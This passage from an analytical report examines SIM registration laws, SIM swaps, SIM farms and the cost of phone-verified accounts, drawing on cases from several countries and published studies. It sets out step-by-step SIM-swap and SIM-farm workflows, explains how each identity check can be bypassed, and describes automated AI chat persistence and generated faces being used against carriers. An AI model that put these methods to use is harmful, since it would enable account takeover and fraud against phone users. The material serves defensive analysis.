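Their arrests suggest why. Officers frequently catch people selling pre-registered SIMs, which someone has already registered so that the buyer's name never appears. A 26-year-old man in Obando, north of Manila, allegedly had 400 for sale, according to Sigales (2026), in *PNP studying possible amendments to SIM Registration Law*. The trade dates back to the first arrests under the law, before the original registration deadline in April 2023, which involved 100 SIMs registered to fictitious people and reportedly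 linked to a mobile wallet, according to Rappler.

Customers can currently register a SIM with any of about 17 types of ID, including a police clearance certificate. The information and communications secretary, Henry Aguda, wants to reduce these to three (the national ID, the passport and the driving licence) and said that using the national ID could make it impossible to falsify an identity. The change might eliminate most registrations under fictitious names, but it would not stop people from registering under their real names and then selling the SIM.

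The police proposals would go further by accepting only the national ID, limiting each person to five SIMs and banning transfers without proper documents, according to Xinhua's *Philippine police arrest 766 cybercrime suspects* (2026). The police also want carriers to activate a SIM only after authenticating the registration, which suggests that some SIMs now work before anyone has checked the name.

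In October the regulator, the National Telecommunications Commission (NTC), began with the most conspicuous cases, giving carriers 15 days to examine everyone with more than 100 numbers under one name (Romero, 2026, *NTC orders 15-day dubious SIM purge*). The law sets no limit on how many numbers a person can have. But carriers must check whether these subscribers still possess and control their SIMs and use them legitimately, and must permanently disconnect any SIMs that fail.

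This is a rare test of premise 3 as well as premise 2, because most registration systems check a customer only once. But the threshold is high enough that a seller can register 400 SIMs under four names, 100 under each, without triggering a review.

Romero notes that the order might also disconnect legitimate users whose SIM is in someone else's name, including those who use it for banking and digital wallets. The NTC has urged people to make sure that the numbers they use are in their own names, which suggests that the register does not reliably show who uses which line.

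Some scammers now need no SIM. They use a portable device that imitates a mobile phone tower. Nearby phones connect to it and receive texts that appear in the same thread as genuine messages from a bank. *Inside SMS Spoofing* (2026), published by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, cites an industry representative's estimate that the device has a range of around 500 metres. One victim in the report followed a link in one of these texts, paid what she thought was a 55-peso shipping fee and was billed more than 19,000 pesos. Her bank treated the payment as valid because she had typed in her SMS code.

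Garrett Silao, the chief information security officer of the carrier Globe, thinks scammers turned to these fake towers in response to earlier protections, such as the blocking of texts that contain links. Carriers cannot see the messages because they never pass through the carriers' networks. Even a perfect register would have no entry for the sender, so fake towers can push up the crime figures whether or not the names on file are right.

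### Tracing suspects

Supporters of registration argue that even if it deters nobody, it gives investigators a name to start from, which is a better argument than the crime totals. In 2003 a government member told the Swiss parliament that 60 to 70% of police interceptions involved prepaid phones, and 90 to 100% of those in organised crime cases, according to a note in the GSMA's 2013 paper. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023), an interview study in Kenya and Tanzania, found overwhelming support for registration, including among people who used a SIM in someone else's name. One participant said that after a SIM swap "you can know the name of the person who has stolen from you".

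The Swiss figures show that criminals like anonymous phones, but not that the same criminals would give their own names if the law required it. After the London bombings of July 2005, a British expert group that included police, intelligence agencies and carriers considered compulsory registration. According to the minister who described its conclusions to parliament, registration "would not deliver any significant new benefits to the investigatory process". The group's report is confidential, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning, but its members included the investigators who would have used the register. In 2012 the European Commission asked every member state for evidence of actual or potential benefits, and concluded that the replies did not justify a common European rule.

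Nigeria is a harder test because it linked SIMs to its national identity numbers specifically to curb insecurity. A year later, the communications minister, Isa Pantami, said no security agency had asked for information from the database to rescue victims, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *One year after NIN-SIM policy, insecurity, scams fester*. By that account, agencies had not used the register to trace kidnappers. It did not seem to deter them either. HumAngle's *Assessing Nigeria’s Digital Battle Against Insecurity Through NIN-SIM Linkage* recounts how a gang abducted a man and his six daughters in Abuja in January 2024 and demanded a ransom of 60 million naira by phone.

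Xinhua reports that Philippine police arrested 766 people for cybercrimes between January and July 2026 and secured 81 convictions, but does not say how many of these cases began with a name in the SIM register. Supporters need that number to show that registration helped, because police can often find a suspect by other means, such as the location of the phone, the numbers it has called or the bank account that received the money.

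Registration probably helps in some cases. An offender who acts on impulse or doesn't expect an investigation may well use their own line. A professional scammer will buy a pre-registered SIM, which costs little compared with what a successful scam brings in. The marketplace in the earlier example, which wants to know whom to pursue if Elena's furniture never arrives, is in the same position as the police but has fewer powers. It can expect to find a careless or unlucky seller through the carrier's records, but much less often a professional fraudster.

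### Mobile money

The other argument for registration is that it gives people access to services that require identification, above all mobile money, which lets them save and send money by phone without a bank account. The GSMA points to Pakistan, where carriers check customers' fingerprints against the national identity database and financial services can rely on the result to meet their own duty to identify customers. ENACT (2020), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, found no evidence in Tanzania that registration reduces crime or helps the police, but it accepted that biometric registration has documented benefits, such as monitoring mobile money transactions.

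This benefit is real, but it doesn't require a law that covers every SIM. As the GSMA argued in 2013, customers who want mobile money will register voluntarily. Voluntary registration may also produce better records, because people who keep savings on a line have a strong reason to be its recorded owner. Otherwise, they may be unable to prove that the money is theirs. Someone who registers only to keep a phone working has little reason to care if the shop uses a cousin's ID.

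Even so, a payment account linked to a line doesn't guarantee that the registered name is correct. The fictitiously registered SIMs in the first Philippine arrests were reportedly linked to a wallet app, and the NTC's purge threatens honest people who do their banking through a line in someone else's name. A website can treat a line with mobile money as better evidence than one without, but it still needs to know how the carrier checked the customer.

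### How accurate a register needs to be

In 2018, carriers in most countries with a registration law had no government database to check customers against, so a shop assistant looked at a document and copied down the details. The GSMA cites Australian law enforcement agencies, which found that customers can get around identity checks fairly easily because shops have difficulty validating documents. Collecting fingerprints does not solve this unless they are compared with existing identity records to confirm that they belong to the named customer. In 2016 Pakistan compared them with its national database, whereas Nigeria stored them in a separate database for SIM registration.

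Even when a shop verifies who is registering a SIM, someone else may use the line. In many countries the head of a household buys phones and activates the SIMs for the whole family. Some people use a SIM registered to a friend because they have no ID, and six interviewees in Kenya and Tanzania thought that registration could force people to do this. In 2020 Tanzanian law did not provide for removing subscribers from the register as soon as the state issued a death certificate, so criminals could use a dead person's details. In all these cases the entry correctly names a real person, and premise 2 holds, but the site still gets the wrong name for its user.

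A register's average error rate is a poor guide to the lines that attackers use, because attackers can seek out the wrongly registered ones. Suppose a country has 100 million lines and 99% are under the right name, which leaves a million under a wrong one. A website that allows one account per number attracts 90,000 honest users and one fraudster, who buys 10,000 of the wrongly registered lines. Of the honest users' lines, 1%, or 900, have a wrong name, and so do all 10,000 of the fraudster's. The site has 10,900 wrong names among its 100,000 accounts, or about 11%, although the register's error rate is only 1%.

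Better checks at the counter reduce the supply of such lines but do not end it. In August 2026, police in Singapore arrested 20 people and were investigating 42 others on suspicion of registering SIMs for illicit purposes, according to the Singapore Police Force's *62 Persons Investigated For Suspected Involvement In Registering Sim Cards* (2026). The protection a site gets from a register therefore depends less on the share of correct names than on how hard it is to get a line under a wrong name.

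## Deceiving the carrier: false registrations and SIM swaps

Premise 3 is that the person on the carrier's file holds the line now. An impostor can violate it by opening a line in someone else's name or by getting the carrier to move an existing subscriber's number to another SIM. A false sign-up also violates premise 2, because the name on file is wrong from the start.

False registrations and SIM swaps don't touch the SIM's secret key. They deceive the employee or automated system at the carrier that decides which person and which number go with each SIM. That decision is usually based on a document, answers to a few questions, or the customer's face.

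### Checking a new customer

Carriers can run four checks when they open a line. A document check examines the customer's ID card, or a photo of it, for signs of forgery. A database look-up checks with a government register that the name and document number belong together. A face match compares the customer's face with a reference photo and produces a similarity score. A liveness check tests whether the camera is seeing a person who is present at that moment, rather than a photo or a generated video.

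Each check stops a different impostor:

| Who signs up | What can stop them | What they can get past |
|---|---|---|
| An invented person with a forged card | Database look-up | A face match against the photo on the forged card |
| An impostor with a real person's details on a forged card | Face match against the state's photo | Look-up of the name and number |
| An impostor with a real person's stolen card | Face match | Document check, and the look-up if nobody has reported the theft |
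| An impostor with stolen details and a generated video of the owner's face | Liveness check | The other three, if the forged card is good enough |
| A sales agent who registers SIMs for nobody in particular | Checks that run on the carrier's or the state's systems | Any check that relies on the agent's word |
| The real person, signing up on someone else's behalf | None of the four | All of them |

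A face match is only as reliable as its reference photo. If the software compares the customer's face with the photo on the card they brought, a forger who puts their own photo on the card will match.

Philippine customers have had to supply a selfie since SIM registration began in 2022, according to Comparitech's survey for that year, yet police still catch people selling pre-registered SIMs by the hundred. In November 2026, Smart became the first Philippine carrier to connect its registration page to the national ID system. Prepaid customers can now type their name and take a live selfie, and registration takes less than a minute instead of about three, as Lopez (2026) reports in *Smart is first PH telco to use National ID verification for SIM sign-ups*. The new check is optional, so a fraudster can choose another form of ID. It would matter far more if the government accepted the police's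 proposal to allow only the national ID.

### Dishonest sellers

The person selling the SIM may be deceiving the carrier. In South Africa, independent distributors earn commission on the airtime that customers load onto the SIMs they hand out, so they want as many active SIMs as possible. Khan (2026), in *Untraceable SIM cards equal untraceable crime*, describes distributors who register SIMs in bulk under fake names and made-up 13-digit ID numbers. They exploit a clause that lets one person register a SIM for another, which legislators meant for spouses and children. Khan, a telecoms executive, puts the share of wrongly registered SIMs at three quarters or more. The article is an opinion piece and does not explain where the figure comes from, but even a much lower one would leave a website little reason to trust a South African subscriber's name.

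Stopping this fraud doesn't require advanced technology, because an invented ID number has no record behind it and a look-up would reject it. Distributors could then switch to real people's ID numbers, which a look-up accepts, so the carrier would also need to match the customer's face against the state's photo. Khan notes that South African banks already do this for customers who register outside a branch.

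Some carriers may be complicit or careless. In June 2026 the South Korean government was seeking to suspend the business of three budget carriers after finding fraudulent activations, Seo reported for the news site inews24.

### South Korea's face check

South Korea has gone furthest in publicly testing a face check. The check is meant to stop criminals from using phones registered to other people, mainly for voice phishing, in which callers pose as officials or relatives to extract money. Police recorded 21,588 such cases in 2025 up to November, with losses of 1.13 trillion won (about $760 million), according to Biometric Update's *South Korea to mandate face biometrics for new mobile numbers by 2026*.

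South Korea began piloting face checks for phone activation on 23 December 2025. Carriers let customers activate a phone even if the check failed, for example after plastic surgery, according to Asia Business Daily's *Facial Recognition Required for Mobile Phone Activation Starting Today*. The ministry planned to make the check official in March 2026 but extended the pilot to the end of June. It wanted time to fix technical problems and collect data on accuracy across demographic groups, Mobile ID World's *South Korea Extends Facial Recognition SIM Registration Pilot to June 2026* reports.

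Tens of thousands of people also signed a petition against the check, partly because hackers had breached a carrier the year before and people can't change their faces if the data leaks. In May the privacy commission told the ministry to improve the scheme, according to *Dispute over the effectiveness of face checks grows* (Kang, 2026).

For the face check, the sales agent generates a QR code, the customer scans it with their own phone, and the carriers' PASS app films the customer's face and compares it with the photo on their ID. Shortly before the check officially began, the reported recognition rate was about 80% for customers signing up remotely and 30% to 40% for those in shops. A retailer told Seo (2026) that fewer than 1% of shop customers were using the check (*Only 1% use it in shops*).

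These rates cover honest customers, so they measure inconvenience. Judging security also requires the share of impostors who pass. Face-matching software returns a score, and the carrier accepts customers who score above a cut-off it chooses. A stricter cut-off stops more impostors but also turns away more honest people. If the face check had been the only way to open a line in June, 60 to 70 of every 100 shop customers would have failed. The carriers could have loosened the cut-off, or the government could have allowed other proofs of identity.

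Since face checks officially started on 6 July, a customer who doesn't want one can use the government's mobile ID app instead, and a customer without a smartphone can bring a resident register extract issued the same day. Until October, shops could also activate a line after a failed face check if they recorded what had happened, according to *Phone face checks start on the 6th* (Park, 2026).

On the first day, one shop in Seoul reported that 1 of its 31 customers had used the face check. Most customers chose the mobile ID or another substitute because repeatedly filming their faces took too long. Only one of the five shops that Seo visited for *First day of face checks* had a device for the check, which matters to customers whose phone is lost or broken. Several people had come in during the previous two days to get a phone without the check.

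The substitutes for the face check limit what it can achieve. Suppose the face check stops 98 of every 100 impostors, while a shop assistant looking at a paper extract stops 70. Impostors who can choose will bring paper, and 30 in 100 will get through however accurate the face check is. Paper was probably the weakest route at the start, because the ministry did not plan to connect a system for checking the extracts until September.

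The face check also doesn't stop people from opening a line in their own name and selling it. Seo describes the ministry's other measures against this. Carriers must warn customers that it is a crime, and will refuse people who activate several expensive phones in a short time. The ministry also plans to limit companies to four new lines in 180 days, because criminals set up firms to obtain phones in bulk.

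Other countries have also adopted biometric checks, but there is less public evidence of the results. Indonesia's biometric rule took effect on 1 July 2026, after a six-month pilot in which new customers could register with either their national identity number or a face scan. The rule is five months old, which is too new for crime figures to show much. Thailand ordered its carriers to strengthen their biometric checks in August 2025, but Thai customers had already been giving fingerprints or face scans for years.

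### How a number moves to someone else

Better checks on new customers do not protect existing ones, because a carrier also has to let people replace a lost phone or a broken SIM. It links the old number to a new SIM, and from then on the network recognises the new SIM's key as that customer's line. In a SIM swap, an attacker asks for this service in the victim's name:

1. The attacker gathers details about the victim, such as the name, number and address.
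2. The attacker contacts the carrier by phone, in a shop or online and asks to move the number to a new SIM or eSIM.
3. The carrier asks for proof of identity, such as a PIN, a recent payment or the answer to a security question.
4. If the carrier accepts the proof, it links the number to the attacker's SIM.
5. The victim's phone loses its connection, and calls and SMS codes go to the attacker.
6. The attacker uses the codes to get into the victim's accounts.

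A fraudulent number transfer has the same result but involves two carriers. In Britain, a customer who wants to change carrier and keep their number asks the old carrier for a porting code and gives it to the new one, which then takes over the number. An attacker who obtains the code can move the number to a carrier where the victim has never been a customer. Recovery is then slower because two companies have to cooperate.

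In *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*, written for the British consumer group Which?, Cavaglieri describes three victims. One of them, Beth, was a Lebara customer. Scammers repeatedly contacted the carrier through its online chat and got the security questions wrong each time. On the third attempt, an adviser agreed to remove Beth's email address from her account even though the scammer had given the wrong digits for a number she often called. When Beth asked about a message confirming a SIM swap, another adviser told her it was a glitch. The criminals took over two bank accounts and her PayPal account and spent about £3,500.

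Joanne rang Vodafone as soon as she received a text thanking her for requesting a SIM swap, but it still took ten days to get her number back.

Ian's attackers first broke into his email, which let them reset his Vodafone password and receive the porting code. At about the same time, someone claiming to be from Vodafone's fraud department rang him, probably to keep his line busy until the transfer went through.

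Better-trained staff would have helped Beth more than Ian. Beth's adviser ignored wrong answers, while Ian's carrier may have followed its procedure, because the request came with a valid code from the right email address.

### The Princeton study

The best controlled evidence on SIM swaps is now seven years old. In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020), Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton University created ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each at five American carriers (AT&T, T-Mobile, Verizon and the resellers Tracfone and US Mobile), for a total of 50 accounts. They used each line for at least a week to build a history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called customer service, said their SIM was faulty and asked to move the number to a new one.

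The assistants acted as a weak attacker who knew only the victim's name and phone number. They followed a script, and when they could not answer a question, they said they had forgotten or gave a wrong answer. They did not fake the caller's number, ask for a manager or use personal data bought from a broker, as a real criminal could.

All 30 SIM-swap attempts at the three big carriers succeeded. SecurityWeek reported that four attempts failed at Tracfone and seven at US Mobile, so the assistants took over 39 of 50 lines, or 78%. They gave no correct answers in any of the nine successful swaps at these two resellers.

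The main fault at the big carriers was in the questions used to verify callers. Some were about recent payments or calls, which an outsider can cause and then describe. Callers also needed only one right answer, even after several wrong ones. One AT&T representative told the caller whether each guess at a date was getting closer.

The study made only ten calls per carrier, and a carrier that let through 74% of such requests overall would let through ten in a row about one time in twenty. The study covered only prepaid accounts, although a brief look at contract accounts suggested, very tentatively, that some carriers checked those customers better. Prepaid lines are cheaper and don't require a credit check, so Lee and colleagues suspected that weak checks put poorer Americans at greater risk.

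They then examined 145 websites that accepted phone codes, to see whether an attacker with a stolen number could get into accounts. At 17 of them the number was enough, because the site accepted a phone code both to reset the password and to log in. At most of the others the attacker would also need the password, but 83 of the 145 recommended or required a set-up that a SIM swap would weaken.

The findings date from 2019, and carriers may have changed their practices since. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. US rules already barred carriers from relying on easily found biographical details to identify callers who asked for call records, but those details could still be enough to take over the line. The FCC cited the study in a later rulemaking, according to Lee's slides. In 2023 the FCC adopted rules requiring carriers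 to use secure checks before they change a SIM or transfer a number, and to notify the customer of the request.

### Is SIM swapping growing?

The American and British figures point in opposite directions. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints that victims send to its internet crime centre, and both the number of SIM-swap complaints and the losses have fallen:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
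|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | $45,400 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | $26,500 |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | $17,900 |

The number of SIM-swap complaints has hardly changed, so most of the drop in losses comes from smaller thefts. Stronger carrier checks could explain this, but so could websites that no longer accept a text message as verification for large transfers. The FBI received more than a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, and SIM swaps accounted for less than 0.1% of that money. That share may understate their role, since victims might report a swap that led to an emptied bank account as an account takeover.

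The British fraud prevention service Cifas collects cases from nearly 800 member organisations, including banks and phone companies. Its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports that unauthorised SIM swaps rose by 402% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* gives the total for those six months as 4,109. That is about a tenth of the nearly 40,000 account takeovers Cifas recorded, and 2% of its fraud cases overall.

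The 402% rise exaggerates the recent trend. It implies only about 820 cases in the first half of 2025. Cifas' *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps* (2025) reports nearly 3,000 cases for 2024, and Cavaglieri reports a 38% rise in 2025, which makes roughly 4,100 for that year. If these figures are consistent, about 3,300 of the 2025 swaps happened in the second half of the year. The total for the first half of 2026 was then about a quarter higher than for the previous six months, and most of the increase came before 2026.

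The two countries' figures count different things. Cifas' count can rise because more members report swaps or get better at recognising them, and the FBI's can fall because fewer victims complain. Together they suggest that SIM swapping is persistent and serious for its victims, but rare relative to the number of phone lines.

### What a recent-swap query repairs

The recent-swap query still works after an impostor has deceived the carrier, because the carrier has an accurate record that it changed the SIM. A bank that asks whether the number has moved to a new SIM in the past ten days will get a correct warning.

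The thieves held Joanne's number for ten days, exactly the period that Vonage's query covers by default. If her bank had run that query before sending each code, it would have had reason to withhold the codes until she recovered the line.

A site has to run the query every time it relies on the number, not only at sign-up. The query also produces many false alarms. Suppose a bank has a million customers, and in any ten days 10,000 of them change SIM for ordinary reasons, such as buying a new phone, while ten fall victim to a swap. Only about one in 1,000 of the SIM changes the query flags is then a theft. The bank can't lock out all 10,010 customers, so it needs another way to identify them, such as a passkey, a login key stored on a device and not tied to a phone number. Some sites might then consider using the passkey from the start.

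A thief also needs the number only long enough to change an account's password and recovery address. The account then stays stolen after the victim gets the number back. The query will flag a line that an impostor has just opened in someone else's name, but once the line is older than the period the site asks about, it looks like an honest customer's.

### One victim or ten thousand accounts

A SIM swap steals one particular line, which is valuable because of what the victim has attached to the number. This fits the FBI's breakdown by age, in which complainants in their forties lost about $16,200 each in 2025, compared with about $2,400 for those under 30, who presumably had less money to take. The method takes a lot of work, and the victim usually finds out within hours because their phone stops working.

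SIM swapping is of little use to someone who wants thousands of accounts on a website. Cifas recorded about 23 swaps a day nationwide in the first half of 2026. By comparison, one man near Manila allegedly had 400 pre-registered SIMs for sale. The people whose names were on those SIMs would not have noticed anything, because their own phones still worked.

The right defence therefore depends on what a site is protecting. If its existing customers hold money, the danger is a SIM swap, and asking the carrier about recent swaps reduces it. That check does almost nothing for a site trying to stop one party from opening many accounts, where the problem is lines that were opened falsely, or opened honestly and then sold. Elena Robles's marketplace has a little of both problems, because a thief could open a seller's account with her stolen number, and a professional fraudster could open dozens with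 other people's numbers.

### Where AI helps an impostor most

AI does not help anyone guess a SIM's key, and a generated image cannot change the government record that a database look-up checks text against. Carriers are more vulnerable when they have to judge a conversation or an image.

Cloned voices add little to an ordinary SIM swap, although they are the most talked-about danger. A cloned voice deceives someone who knows the original, such as a relative, or a system that has stored a recording of it, but a call-centre worker has normally never heard the customer. In the Princeton study, 39 of 50 attempts succeeded without any imitation, since the same assistant played both the victim and the attacker. Beth's attackers typed instead of speaking.

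Automated persistence may be the greater danger. Beth's scammers needed three conversations, and a program that can write like a worried customer could hold as many as it needed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of reaching a careless adviser, seven attempts give a 52% chance of succeeding at least once, and 22 give 90%. This assumes the carrier treats each attempt as new. A simple remedy is to count failed attempts on each account and lock it after a few, as Cavaglieri more or less suggests when she says repeated failures should be a warning sign.

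AI weakens identity checks most when customers sign up remotely, because the carrier sees only the images they send. Image generators can produce a convincing photo of an ID card and a moving face to match. Cifas reports growing concern about synthetic identities, AI-enabled impersonation and digitally altered documents. It also found that identity fraud in the telecoms sector rose 87% in 2024, but that figure covers all methods, including simply using stolen details.

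The liveness check may be the only safeguard against an impostor who already has a real person's details, and carriers are relying on it more as they move registration from shops to phones. Smart's new one-minute sign-up depends on a live selfie, and Ghana recently re-registered its subscribers through a self-service app. In South Korea, honest customers pass the remote face check more than twice as often as the shop version, but the remote check has no sales assistant to see who is holding the phone.

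A stronger remote check would require something a generator cannot make, such as South Korea's mobile ID. The state issues this credential to a particular person's phone, so an impostor would have to obtain that phone and unlock it. The customers who used it on the first day to avoid being filmed may have given their carriers better evidence than the face check would have.

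## One person, many lines: SIM farms and the price of a verified account

Premise 4 is that each person can get only a few lines, and so only a few accounts. Even if carriers had the right name for every line, this would not be guaranteed. One person could still buy five SIMs under their own name, and a website that allows one account per number would count that person five times. This is why Adler and colleagues say phone numbers are not scarce enough to tell users apart. Businesses now sell the use of a phone number for a single text message, and their price lists show how scarce the numbers are.

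### Why a number is not a person

Many people have more than one line, for example to keep work calls separate or to use a cheap data plan alongside an old number. Mexico's carriers have linked more lines to the national register than the country has mobile phone users. The Philippine registration law doesn't limit how many numbers one person can have.

Some numbers aren't tied to a phone. Communications platforms rent out virtual numbers, which receive messages in software, to firms that text their customers. Anton Dek, a Cambridge researcher, explains in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that a buyer can easily get thousands of these at a low price each. Other websites, called public gateways, show everyone the texts arriving at a shared number. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research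 that says people use these gateways mainly to get around verification.

Carriers also eventually reassign numbers that customers give up. A website that already has an account under a reassigned number must choose between turning away an honest newcomer and letting a second account open. If it always allows the second account, anyone who keeps a number long enough can claim to be its new owner. The carrier's tenure query helps, but only where the carrier offers it.

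The biggest weakness is that each website counts accounts separately. A number already used on one site is still treated as unused on the next, so even under a strict limit of one account per number, someone with a single SIM can open an account on each of hundreds of sites.

### How a SIM farm makes money

A SIM farm is equipment that runs many SIMs at once. The new British ban applies to devices that can use five or more, either together or by switching between them, according to Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*. Some farms send scam texts. Others mostly receive texts, and sell the codes in them:

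1. The operator buys SIMs in bulk and puts them in SIM boxes, devices that connect dozens of SIMs to the mobile network and to a computer.
2. A customer chooses a website and a country from the seller's list, pays, and gets a phone number.
3. The customer enters the number on the website, which texts a code to it.
4. The SIM box receives the text, and the seller's software passes the code to the customer.
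5. The customer types in the code, and the account is open. The seller can now offer the same number for any other website.

Software can do all of this on both sides. The seller provides possession of a phone line for a minute or two, much like a friend whose number a user borrows at Google's suggestion.

The profit comes from step 5. Dek says that sellers recover the cost of a SIM from the verifications in greatest demand, then profit from the many less popular platforms. Suppose a farm sells one number once for each of seven well-known services, at the worldwide average prices that the University of Cambridge reports. It would earn $1.02 from WhatsApp, $0.89 from Telegram, $0.12 from Amazon, $0.11 each from TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.10 each from X and Instagram. The total is $2.45, of which the two messaging apps account for $1.91. If the SIM cost a dollar, the WhatsApp sale alone would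 cover it. A real farm will not sell every code, but it can also try to sell codes for several hundred other sites.

### The Cambridge price index

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) presents the best evidence on prices, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). The index tracks the daily price of an SMS verification in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms, including social networks, marketplaces, dating apps and crypto exchanges.

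The team found seventeen sellers, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. The index uses data from four of them at a time. The Jerusalem Post names these as SMSActivate, 5Sim, SMShub and SMSPVA. COTSI's *Methodology* explains that a program collects each seller's price and how many verifications it has in stock, and that the average gives more weight to sellers with more stock. If one seller offers 9,000 codes at 10 cents and another offers 1,000 at 60 cents, the average is 15 cents.

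These are therefore asking prices, weighted by stock rather than sales. The team also suspected several sellers of reselling other sellers' stock, which could make supply look larger than it is. Samuel Woolley, a University of Pittsburgh academic who reviewed the paper, considered its method of measuring the cost sound.

From 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025 the averages for five countries were as follows. The table adds Indonesia, which The Jerusalem Post puts at 10 cents or less, and shows whether each country requires buyers to register a SIM:

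| Country | Average price of a verification | SIM registration required |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | yes |
| Australia | $3.24 | yes |
| United States | $0.26 | no |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | no |
| Indonesia | $0.10 or less | yes |
| Russia | $0.08 | yes |

The cost of a verified account depends on how often verification fails as well as on the asking price. When the researchers tried to verify US accounts on Facebook, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If both sellers charged the American average of 26 cents and kept the money when a code failed, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second. Some platforms also ban the internet address used for a failed registration.

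Dek attributes much of the difference to the kind of number. A virtual number often carries data showing that it belongs to a communications platform, and many websites now refuse such numbers. A SIM or eSIM from an ordinary carrier looks much like any other customer's. Websites can filter out the cheapest numbers, which pushes sellers towards real SIMs and raises the price, but the buyer then gets a genuine carrier line.

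SMSPVA objects to the researchers' description of it as a "gray market" operator. It told The Jerusalem Post that it operates legally and that its customers include software testers, marketers and people who want to protect their personal data. Some customers surely do want privacy, since a spare number lets them avoid giving a shop their own. But a website can't tell them from someone running a thousand fake accounts, because both pass its phone check.

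### Why some countries cost sixty times more

The university attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIMs and to photo ID rules. The cost of SIMs is a plausible cause because farms have to buy them, but the effect of the ID rules is less clear. Four of the six countries in the table require SIM registration, and they include the two with the highest prices and the two with the lowest. The United Kingdom doesn't require registration, but its price is about the same as in Indonesia, which does.

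Six countries are too few to show what drives prices in 197, and shops apply some of the laws much more strictly than others. An ID check may deter farms only where SIMs are also expensive and sellers are careful. A farm can still operate under a rule that requires a name if someone supplies names in bulk, as South African distributors and Philippine sellers of pre-registered SIMs reportedly do.

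Price also depends on demand, but heavy demand does not necessarily make a country's codes expensive, because the sellers keep millions of American and British verifications available. Where demand is low, codes may be cheap even if they are hard to get.

A rule change gives a better test than a comparison between countries. Indonesia made biometric registration compulsory in July 2026, a year after the study's data end. If the new rule keeps SIMs away from farms, Indonesian codes should have become more expensive since then relative to those of similar countries. The index would show this within weeks, and unlike the crime figures, it would measure how easily one buyer can get many lines, which is what matters for premise 4.

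Russia targeted the trade directly by banning people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 the sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers. Sellers operating from Russia continued to offer numbers from other countries, so the law protected websites only from Russian numbers.

### Prices before elections

The researchers also looked at verification prices for eight large platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link with elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

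Their explanation is that users of Telegram and WhatsApp can see the phone number, including its country code, so anyone posing as a local voter needs a local number. A Facebook account opened with a Russian number can post about an American election without most readers noticing where the number is from. This fits the pattern well, but the prices do not show who was buying. Legitimate campaigners might also want more local numbers in those weeks, and sellers could raise prices because they expect demand.

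A 15 per cent rise in WhatsApp's average price is only about 15 cents. That is unlikely to deter a political operation, though a campaign's total cost depends on more than verification codes.

### What happens after the code

A platform can still remove an account after its phone number is verified. WhatsApp told The Jerusalem Post that it also screens users by technical and behavioural signals, which may help explain why its verifications cost ten times as much as those for X. The gap is wider in the United States, where a WhatsApp verification costs about $3 and one for X about 8 cents.

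Other platforms remove fake accounts slowly. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024), a NATO-accredited research centre bought likes, comments and shares for 44 posts and tracked the accounts that delivered them. On average, the platforms removed 15% of these accounts within four weeks. X removed 50%, Facebook 25%, TikTok 3% and YouTube 2%.

Removal raises the cost of each account that lasts. If half of the accounts disappear, the cost per lasting account doubles, and if only 15% disappear, it rises by about 18%. Prices of ready-made fake accounts had mostly fallen since 2022, and the price of X accounts had fallen by more than three quarters, so X's better removal rate is less of an obstacle than it seems. The experiment is not entirely independent of the Cambridge index, because the firm Trementum worked on both.

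### Will number verification end the trade?

COTSI measures the cost of defeating a texted code. Number verification sends no code, so a seller who only forwards texts would fail it. The 2026 roll-outs could therefore put the simplest code sellers out of business on sites that require the new check.

Farms with real SIMs can adapt to number verification. The University of Cambridge notes that farms also route customers' web traffic through mobile networks to hide where it comes from. If a farm sends a customer's sign-up over the mobile data of one of its own SIMs, number verification should return "true", because that SIM holds the number. In the Wi-Fi version, the farm's SIM can answer the challenge correctly, like any other SIM.

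The farm would have to handle a whole sign-up instead of catching one text, and for the Wi-Fi method it would also need suitable phones or software that imitates them. Both should raise the price of a verified account, but the carrier's answer still wouldn't show how many people are behind the lines, because it confirms only that a device holds a line, which is true of every line in the farm.

### How sharing a number lowers the price

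A study that Google published in 2014 shows that SIM farms' customers were already reusing phone numbers across accounts. Numbers that supported five or more accounts held 58% of the abusive accounts. At the time, sellers charged $140 for a thousand verification codes, or 14 cents each, and between $140 and $420 for a thousand SIMs. Maleki and colleagues use these prices to model how much an attacker actually pays.

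The model splits the cost of an account into a part that accounts can share and a part that each one must pay for itself:

cost per account = K/m + c

Each account costs K/m + c, where K is the price of the SIM, m is the number of accounts it verifies, and c is the cost of everything else each account needs. At Google, c was 0.57 cents, which covered an email address and paying someone to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to stop bots. With a 42-cent SIM that verifies five accounts, each account costs 42/5 + 0.57, or about 9 cents. With a 14-cent SIM, it costs about 3.4 cents.

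A defender who assumed that every account needed its own 14-cent code would have estimated a cost of 14.57 cents per account, which is 1.6 times the true cost with the expensive SIM and 4.3 times with the cheap one. The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents, less than a seller could have charged without sharing numbers or finding a cheaper source. Free internet phone numbers were one such source. Prices across the market fell by 30 to 40% while abusers relied heavily on these numbers, and recovered after Google penalised sign-ups from the worst providers.

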